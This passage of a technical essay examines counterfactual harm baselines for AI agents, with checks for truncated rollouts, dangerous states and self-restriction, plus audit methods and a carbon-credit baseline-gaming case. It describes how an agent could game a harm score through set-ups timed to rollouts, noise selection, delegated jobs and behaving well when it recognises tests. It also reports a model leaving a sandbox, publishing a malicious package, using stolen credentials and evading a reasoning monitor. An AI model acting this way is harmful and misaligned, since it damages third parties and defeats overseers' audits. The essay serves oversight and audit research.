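2. Follow the policy. At each step, subtract the average table value after the agent's action from the average after a noop, set negative results to zero, and add the rest to the stepwise total.
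3. Run inaction from the start and calculate the harm at the end against that baseline.
4. Report every run in which the two figures differ, together with the steps at which the outcome of inaction rose or fell.

Taking the average in the second step ensures that a noop always scores zero, even when it happens to precede bad luck.

The table gives the check's results for the vessel and for the robot that rescues a vase worth 10 near a lamp worth 8.

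| Run | Rollouts | Stepwise total | Initial inaction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel, vents indoors | 10 steps | 0 | 80 | −80 |
| Vessel, vents indoors | Complete | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| Vessel, vents outdoors | 10 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vessel, vents outdoors | Complete | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| Robot rescues vase | Complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot rescues vase, then puts it back | Complete | 10 | 0 | +10 |
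| Robot rescues vase, then breaks lamp | Complete | 8 | 0 | +8 |

A negative difference is the more serious result. In a world without chance events, complete rollouts cannot give a stepwise total below the initial inaction figure, so a negative difference proves that the rollouts were too short to include all the damage. The first row is an example.

A positive difference is the credit that truncation removes, either for a repair or for an unrelated good deed. The order of events helps to distinguish the two. If the outcome of inaction falls and then rises, the agent has usually made a repair, as when the careful agent's outcome falls from 100 to 0 and then recovers. However, an agent that breaks the lamp first and then saves the vase produces the same pattern. A rise followed by a fall suggests offsetting or netting, as with the robot that returns the vase, where the outcome of inaction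 rises from 8 to 18 and then falls back.

The check flags nothing if inaction is catastrophic from the start. In the example where the agent takes over a fast-moving car, both baselines end in a crash, so the check finds no difference between them.

### Finding the states where inaction is catastrophic

The second check deals with that case. The designer says which states count as catastrophes and chooses a probability $p$. The verifier then calculates, for each state $s$, the probability $q(s)$ that inaction from there leads to a catastrophe. This is 1 in a catastrophic state, and elsewhere

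$$q(s)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\text{noop})\,q(s')$$

with the smallest solution taken if there are several. The dangerous set $D$ contains every state with $q(s)\ge p$. The verifier reports a policy if it is more likely to enter $D$ than inaction from the start would be, and reports separately if the starting state is already in $D$.

An agent that does nothing can still enter $D$ by chance, but only rarely if the starting state is safe. At least a fraction $p$ of those entries end in catastrophe, so the probability of entering is at most $q(s_0)/p$. For example, if inaction from the start has a 1% chance of catastrophe and $p$ is 0.5, the inactive agent enters $D$ at most 2% of the time. A policy that enters $D$ far more often than this bound is creating the danger.

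In the vessel example, the catastrophe is a burst. Any charged vessel will burst if the agent does nothing for long enough, so $q$ is 1 in every charged state. The policy that vents indoors enters $D$ when it charges the vessel, stays there for 25 steps, and leaves when it shuts the vessel down. An agent that does nothing from the start never enters $D$, so the verifier reports the policy. It also reports the careful policy that vents outdoors, because that policy enters $D$ at the same step.

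In a state with catastrophe probability $q$, the stepwise baseline ignores a share $q$ of any further damage to things the catastrophe would destroy. A designer who chooses the threshold $p=0.1$ therefore accepts that the baseline may ignore just under 10% of such damage outside $D$. For example, suppose the vessel has a relief valve that prevents a burst in 95% of cases, so that $q$ is 0.05 once the vessel is charged. With complete rollouts, charging it has a harm of 5. Each venting into the storeroom ruins 4 units that would have survived with probability 0.95, and so has a harm of 3.8. The careless agent's truncated total is 81 and the careful agent's is 5, whereas both were 100 without the valve.

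### Holding the agent's options fixed

The third check looks for self-restriction. It applies to any score that depends on what the agent could do, and works as follows:

1. Record the actions available to the agent at the start and what each of them does.
2. Follow the policy and calculate the score as the property defines it.
3. Follow the same path again, but calculate what the agent could do as if it still had all of its original actions.
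4. Report any run whose score changes.

In Armstrong's corridor, this raises the blocking robot's score from 0.209 to 0.605, the same as for the open short route.

The verifier has to know which variables describe the agent's options and which describe the world. A lock on the robot's own wheel clearly concerns the agent's options, but a locked door affects other people too. One test is to reset the variable and see whether anybody's utility under inaction changes. If it does, as it might for the door, the verifier should leave the variable as it is and treat the change as an effect on the world.

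All three checks can miss delegation combined with netting, for example when the robot starts a helper that saves the vase and breaks the lamp. Both baselines give a harm of zero, no catastrophe follows, and the robot's options need not change. The property therefore still has to count the vase and the lamp separately.

### What a bound guarantees

If the rollouts are complete and the truncated stepwise losses sum to at most $\varepsilon$, then by the earlier accounting identity, the expected net loss relative to inaction from the start is also at most $\varepsilon$.

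The guarantee covers the net loss, so it doesn't bound harm as Richens and colleagues define it. Treatment 2 would pass with $\varepsilon=0$ because it improves the average outcome by 0.3, even though it kills some patients who would have recovered. A low expected loss also doesn't rule out a rare disaster, since an expected loss of 1 unit of stock is compatible with a 1% chance of losing all 100.

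A limit on the loss at each step is much weaker than a limit on the total loss. If no step may lose more than $\varepsilon$, an agent that acts for $H$ steps can lose $H\varepsilon$. With a limit of 4 per step, an agent could ruin 4 units of stock 25 times in a row and leave nothing, without breaking the limit. Dividing the limit by $H$ restores the guarantee, but it also forbids harmless policies. Keeping the total within 5 over 25 steps would limit each step's loss to 0.2, which rules out a single loss of 4. A better method is to add a running total of the losses to the state and have the verifier prove that the total never exceeds $\varepsilon$.

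Rollouts that are too short void the guarantee, as the vessel shows, but a verifier can find out how long they need to be. Rollouts of $h$ steps are long enough if, in every state the agent or the baseline can reach, the outcome of inaction no longer changes after $h$ steps. The vessel needs 12 steps. With 11, it still looks harmless at the moment the agent charges it. If the world keeps changing under inaction, there may be no such $h$ before the episode ends.

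The guarantee also stops at the end of the episode. An agent that finishes with the vessel charged, 5 steps before the stock is destroyed, has done no harm by then. The designer can detect this later harm by continuing both runs under inaction after the agent's last action until nothing further changes.

### Whether the set-up was necessary

The second check can show that an agent created a danger, but whether the task justified creating it depends on what else the agent could have done and what people would accept.

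The verifier can resolve part of this question by checking whether another policy could complete the task without entering $D$. It turns every state in $D$ into a dead end, then finds the policy with the highest probability of completing the task in the modified model. Gerlach and colleagues note that finding a policy that maximizes the probability of an outcome is a well-established problem in verification.

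Suppose the agent's task is to heat a building, and it can use either the vessel or an electric heater. The heater completes the task without entering $D$, so the verifier finds that the vessel was unnecessary. If the task is instead to run the vessel for 20 ventings, no policy can complete it without charging the vessel, so the verifier finds that entering $D$ was unavoidable. But the verifier would then clear a careless agent as well as a careful one.

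In a more demanding version, the verifier calculates the least time that any successful policy must spend in $D$. Charging the vessel and venting 20 times takes 21 steps, after which the agent can shut it down. The careless agent spent 25 steps there because it waited 4 steps so that the burst would fall within the rollout. This check detects the wait but not the damage, since an agent that vents indoors without waiting also takes 21 steps. The verifier should therefore also calculate the least damage that any successful policy must cause. Here that is 0, so all 80 units of the careless agent's damage were avoidable.

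The remedy has limits even in a perfect model. A policy that avoids $D$ may still be worse, for example if the electric heater would scorch 30 units of stock. It may also be far too slow. Walking to the store avoids ever being in a moving car, but whether it counts as completing the task depends on the deadline. The designer has to set a deadline and limits on extra effort and other damage, and these choices can reverse the verdict. The verdict also depends on which actions the model includes. If the modeller leaves out venting outdoors, the verifier will classify the damage as necessary.

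### Guaranteed safe AI and the choice of baseline

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, is the most prominent proposal for relying on proofs of this kind. It combines a world model, a safety specification that describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A counterfactual harm property could serve as the specification, and the proof would then assume its baseline. A proof that the careless vessel operator meets a stepwise bound of zero with 10-step rollouts would be valid.

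People can also reasonably disagree about the baseline. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose automated system is more accurate than human doctors overall but sometimes misses an operable tumour. A patient with such a tumour dies, and the family claims that a human would probably have found it. The hospital may reply that using the system is the best policy, so the comparison should include only outcomes that could occur under that policy. Each side could produce a valid proof using its own baseline. Beckers and colleagues' definition makes the source of the disagreement explicit, but neither the definition nor a better verifier would settle it.

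Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticises hopes for such guarantees, mainly arguing that proofs about a model don't amount to strong guarantees about the physical world. This objection is about the world model rather than baselines specifically, but it is especially strong for a counterfactual property, which also depends on the model's prediction of a world that nobody can observe.

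The choice of baseline therefore needs a justification separate from the proof. At a minimum, whoever presents the proof should state the baseline, the meaning of the noop, the length of the rollouts and how the property adds up gains and losses. They should also report the result under the other inaction baseline. For the vessel, readers would then see a harm of 80 as well as the harm of zero, and would know to ask which baseline was appropriate.

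## Auditing when the model or the policy is only partly known

A proof that a policy meets a harm property assumes a complete model of the world, a fixed policy and an agreed noop. An auditor of a deployed agent rarely has any of these. The agent may be a language model working on real servers, where nobody can list every state or predict every action. The auditor then has to estimate harm from simulations, logs and test runs, and the agent may be able to exploit errors in those estimates.

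### What "doing nothing" means for a deployed agent

A gridworld robot stands still when it takes the noop, but a deployed agent may have scheduled programs, opened accounts and instructed other agents, all of which carry on when it stops. "Doing nothing" could mean that the agent takes no further action while its programs continue, that its programs stop too, or that nobody ever deployed the agent. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that never acts can still differ from one that was never deployed, because its presence alone can influence the environment. For example, staff may stop checking a folder once they know that an agent is looking after it.

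Suppose an agent looks after a shared drive. On Monday it schedules a job that will run on Saturday and delete 40 files that people want. On Friday the agent deletes 30 of those files itself, and on Saturday the job deletes the other 10. The harm, in files lost, depends on the meaning of "doing nothing":

| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Monday's scheduling | Friday's deletions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
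| Agent stops, job continues, 2-day rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent stops, job continues, complete rollouts | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Agent and job both stop | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Nobody ever deployed the agent | – | – | 40 |

If the job stops in the rollouts, the 10 files lost on Saturday never count against any action, and an agent that left all 40 to the job would score zero. It therefore seems best to use long rollouts in which everything the agent has started continues. The auditor should also simulate stopping everything, because that shows whether the operators could safely shut the agent down. Both simulations require a list of the agent's running programs, accounts, passwords and instructions to other agents.

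An incident from 2026 shows how the effects of an action can outlast it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the company asked its language model Claude Mythos 5 to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package sent out the security company's credentials, and the model used them to access more of that company's systems.

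If the model had done nothing after publishing the package, the 15 systems could still have run it, although the later break-in would not have happened. The incident wasn't baseline gaming, because the model was trying to win the exercise and had no harm score to lower. But a comparison one step after publication would have shown only an extra package in a registry. An auditor also can't rely on complaints to find such effects, since Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by its incidents and neither had noticed anything.

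### Missing variables

The model had no information that the security company existed when it published the package. An auditor's simulator would probably have left the company out too, in which case a rollout would have shown no harm to the company.

Wrong predictions about inaction can also keep a loss that the auditor sees from being counted as harm. Let $\hat B$ be the predicted outcome of inaction and $U$ the actual outcome, so that the measured harm is $\max\{0,\hat B-U\}$. If a simulator wrongly predicts that damp would have ruined 30 units of stock anyway, the agent can ruin 30 units without any measured harm. If the simulator overlooks damp that would have ruined 30 units, a harmless agent can appear to have caused that loss. An agent that can influence the simulator's data therefore has a reason to make inaction look worse than it is.

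Sometimes a cruder model gives a better answer. For the careless agent with the pressure vessel, a detailed model with 10-step rollouts gives a harm of 0. A model that includes the stock but not the vessel predicts that the stock would have been safe, and so gives the correct harm of 80. However, this cruder model predicts no danger if the agent charges the vessel and walks away. An auditor can run both models and examine any damage that counts as harm under the cruder model but not under the detailed one.

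Marklund and colleagues suggest representing what the designer doesn't know by treating the world's dynamics, its starting state and people's preferences as random quantities. Some of the uncertainty comes from missing facts, and some from not having had time to write down what the designer could in principle specify. An auditor has both kinds, and could calculate harm under several plausible models. The auditor should report the worst case as well as the average, because the average alone would be misleading. If nine of ten equally plausible models give a harm of 0 and the tenth gives 80, the average is 8, which is within a margin of 10.

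### Changing the length of the rollouts

A verifier with a complete model can work out how long the rollouts need to be. An auditor without one can recalculate the harm with rollouts of different lengths and see whether the result changes. For the vessel, where the careless agent waits for 4 steps before venting, the totals are:

| Length of rollouts | Agent vents indoors | Agent vents outdoors |
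|---|---|---|
| 0–6 steps | 80 | 0 |
| 7–11 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 12 steps or more | 100 | 100 |

The careless agent's harm falls from 80 to 0 as the rollouts get longer, because they start to include a burst that stops the damage from counting as harm. The careful agent's harm never falls in this way. Such a drop is a reason to look for a set-up, although a disaster that the agent did nothing to cause would also produce one.

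The agent could avoid the drop by waiting longer. If it starts venting only when the vessel is one step from bursting, the harm is 0 for every rollout length up to 11 steps. The auditor would then see only the jump to 100 at 12 steps, which the careful agent also produces. The auditor therefore needs to keep the rollout lengths secret and include some much longer than any used in the agent's training. Even then, the rollouts can't rule out a process that takes longer than the longest rollout.

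### Chaotic worlds

Longer rollouts bring a different problem in worlds where small differences grow quickly. A difference of one part in a million that doubles every day becomes as large as the whole after 20 days. By then, the simulated worlds with and without the agent may have different weather, whatever the agent did.

A single comparison is then almost useless for measuring harm. Suppose the two outcomes have become independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 and the same mean. A harmless agent will average about 5.6 units of measured harm, because truncation counts the runs in which the agent happens to do better as zero harm. An agent that causes 2 units of damage will average about 6.7. Chance differences with a standard deviation of about 14 will hide that gap in any one comparison.

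Averaging the differences without truncation reveals the 2 units, but estimating that average to within 1 unit at 95% confidence takes about 770 pairs of runs. The average also lets benefits in some runs offset harms in others. Describing the world in less detail may reduce the noise, but Lindner and colleagues warn that chaotic effects can still appear in coarse features such as the weather. They add that the problem becomes more apparent as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

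An agent could also exploit the noise. Suppose it simulates 100 trivial variations of a harmful plan, such as starting a second later, and chooses the one that turns out best by chance. That outcome will be about 25 units better than average, enough to hide 25 units of damage if the auditor uses the same simulation. The auditor can remove this advantage by rerunning the chosen plan with new random events.

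### How much a clean test record proves

An auditor who can run the agent but not inspect its policy can test it by paired simulation, running the same simulated world with the agent acting and with it doing nothing. A run is clean if the harm stays within the margin. If the agent fails at a rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence, the auditor needs

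$$0.99^n\le 0.05$$

The auditor needs 299 runs with no failures to exclude a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Excluding a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, and excluding one above 0.01% takes 29,956. If one run fails, the auditor needs 473 runs in total to exclude a rate above 1%.

Even a failure rate below 1% may be too high. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a day could pass all 299 tests and still cause nearly 100 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble deployment. If an auditor runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and failure depends only on the scenario, the 300 clean runs count as 30 and rule out only failure rates above 9.5%.

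Random tests may also miss rare opportunities to game the baseline. If the agent can create a set-up in one situation in 1,000, 299 random runs have only a 26% chance of including such a situation. The auditor should therefore build some scenarios around these opportunities, but someone has to think of them first. In a later review, published in September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

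The definition of a clean run matters even more. The careless agent with the vessel would pass all 299 tests if the property used 10-step rollouts, because the harm would be 0 each time. More runs can't correct a property that the agent has learned to game, so the auditor should also count a run as a failure if the agent causes damage that the property excuses only because of a set-up.

### Agents that recognise tests

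This arithmetic holds only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Suppose it fails in 1% of deployed tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It will then fail in 0.1% of tests, so the auditor needs 2,995 clean runs instead of 299. If it recognises every test, no number of runs is enough.

This problem arises in a measurement from Anthropic's September review. Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI incident and ran newer models in it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In every run where the newer models did so, they had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated. They might therefore behave better on real systems, and Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the results. The measured rate would be too low if an agent behaves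 well only in tests, and too high if it is more willing to do damage in a simulation. In either case, the 299-run calculation doesn't give a bound for deployment.

An agent's statement that it is in a simulation is also weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. In July, Anthropic attributed the original incidents largely to the models' stated belief that the real internet was part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that the models' reasoning was biased towards this conclusion. When the researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, with edits that made the environment look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the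 monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

The same editing method could help detect baseline gaming. An auditor can take a transcript from just before the agent would create a set-up and rerun it many times, changing only whether the agent is told that somebody is calculating its harm. If the agent creates the set-up more often when it expects a calculation, it is probably responding to the score. The auditor should also vary the signs that the run is a test, since mentioning a harm calculation may be one of them.

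### Carbon credits for destroying waste gas

Chemical plants are a real case of behaviour following a baseline under audit. The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, lets industrialised countries use credits from emission cuts in developing countries. Some plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 earned credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product with 11,700 times the warming effect of the same weight of carbon dioxide. The number of credits depended on how much HFC-23 the plant would supposedly have produced and released without the scheme.

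Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a filing by a campaign group, describes the baseline rule. The scheme credited waste up to a fixed ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22. The ratio was the lower of 3% and the plant's lowest annual ratio in a three-year period between 2000 and 2004. For a plant without records, it was 1.5%. The scheme also capped the HCFC-22 output eligible for credits at the plant's highest annual output in that period.

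A plant couldn't earn more by exceeding its credited ratio of HFC-23 to refrigerant, but it lost credits if it fell below that ratio. At 3%, each tonne of refrigerant comes with 30 kilograms of HFC-23, worth 351 credits of one tonne of carbon dioxide each. At 1.1%, the same tonne of refrigerant would yield about 129 credits. Plants therefore had a reason to keep producing waste they could have avoided.

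Carbon Market Watch compared more than 160 monitoring reports. Most plants had kept their ratios at or just above the credited level, although the ratios had varied much more before the scheme. Two plants could earn no credits in some reporting periods because they had already reached their annual production limits. Both ran at much lower ratios in those periods, one as low as 1.1%. Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, then cut or stopped production until the first day of the next crediting year. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits.

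The scheme's own technical panel was more cautious. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, from November 2010, accepts the allegations about specific plants but adds that some others behaved in the opposite way. It also reports that 14 of the 19 plants had their highest output in the last year of the baseline period. Those plants may have been raising their future limits, but demand was growing and some plants had switched from making other chemicals. Plants that stopped production at the limit may also have done so because it was a convenient time for annual maintenance. The panel could not tell which plants had inflated baselines, but it recommended changing the rules. By then, the 19 projects had received 52% of all the credits issued under the mechanism.

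The periods without credits are the strongest evidence, because they show how the same plant behaves when it is no longer paid for waste. But there were only two, too few to show how much of the waste across all 19 plants was avoidable.

The CDM Executive Board suspended the rule for new use and considered lower ratios. Its *Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001* mentions 1.0%, or 1.2% if a plant also destroyed the waste from production lines outside the scheme. The Board adopted a revised rule in November 2011, according to its *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011). In the press release *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011), EIA, another campaign group, puts the cut in credits at two thirds and argues that it still left an incentive to overproduce. Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2%, well below any ratio the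 industry had achieved, so that no plant could gain by keeping its ratio high.

A related scheme in Russia showed a similar pattern. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) summarises a study that found at least two chemical plants had produced more HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride without a matching rise in their main products. Rappler reports Schneider's estimate that four Russian plants had issued 28 to 33 million excess credits since 2011.

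### Inflating normal electricity use

The carbon scheme took its baseline from past records, but some baselines depend on behaviour that people can still change. For example, an electricity company may pay customers to use less than they normally do. Suppose it defines a factory's normal use as the average over ten working days, then keeps that figure fixed while the factory claims reductions. The factory needs 100 units a day. If it leaves idle machines running during the ten days and uses 130 units a day, it can later return to 100 and claim a reduction of 30 units a day.

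At a price of 1 per unit, the extra electricity costs 300. If the company pays 2 for each unit saved, the factory earns 60 a day and makes a profit from the sixth day. The meter shows a reduction, although the factory has saved nothing compared with what it needs. An auditor could detect this by comparing electricity use with the factory's output, or with its use before anybody announced the measurement dates. Setting the baseline from those earlier records would remove the incentive, as long as the factory's needs hadn't changed since.

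### Which signs carry over to AI agents

A change in behaviour while somebody is setting the baseline is a useful warning sign for AI agents too. If the baseline for a town restarts each January, an agent could let services decline in December to make the next year's comparison easier. Auditors can look for declines just before a restart and recoveries just after it, and can measure the baseline on dates the agent can't predict. As with the plants, an innocent cause such as seasonal demand could produce the same pattern, so auditors need to compare it with a similar period when no restart was due.

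The check for bunching at a limit also applies to agents. If an agent's harm is just below $\varepsilon$ in run after run on widely different tasks, the agent may be using up its allowance. An agent that repeatedly creates and then removes dangers the task doesn't require resembles a plant that produces waste in order to destroy it.

Switching off the reward is less informative for AI agents than it was for the plants. The operators knew when they could earn no credits, so they could change the process in response. A trained policy usually doesn't observe its penalty, so an agent that learned to game the baseline in training may go on doing so after the auditor switches the penalty off. Unchanged behaviour doesn't rule out gaming. A better test is to train a second agent without the penalty and see whether it also creates the set-up.

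Comparing agents also takes more care than comparing plants. The plants had different equipment, managers and histories, so an unusual ratio at one could stand out against the others. Copies of the same AI model may all game the baseline in the same way, and then each would look normal beside the rest. The auditor needs a separate point of comparison, such as a differently trained agent or a person doing the same task.
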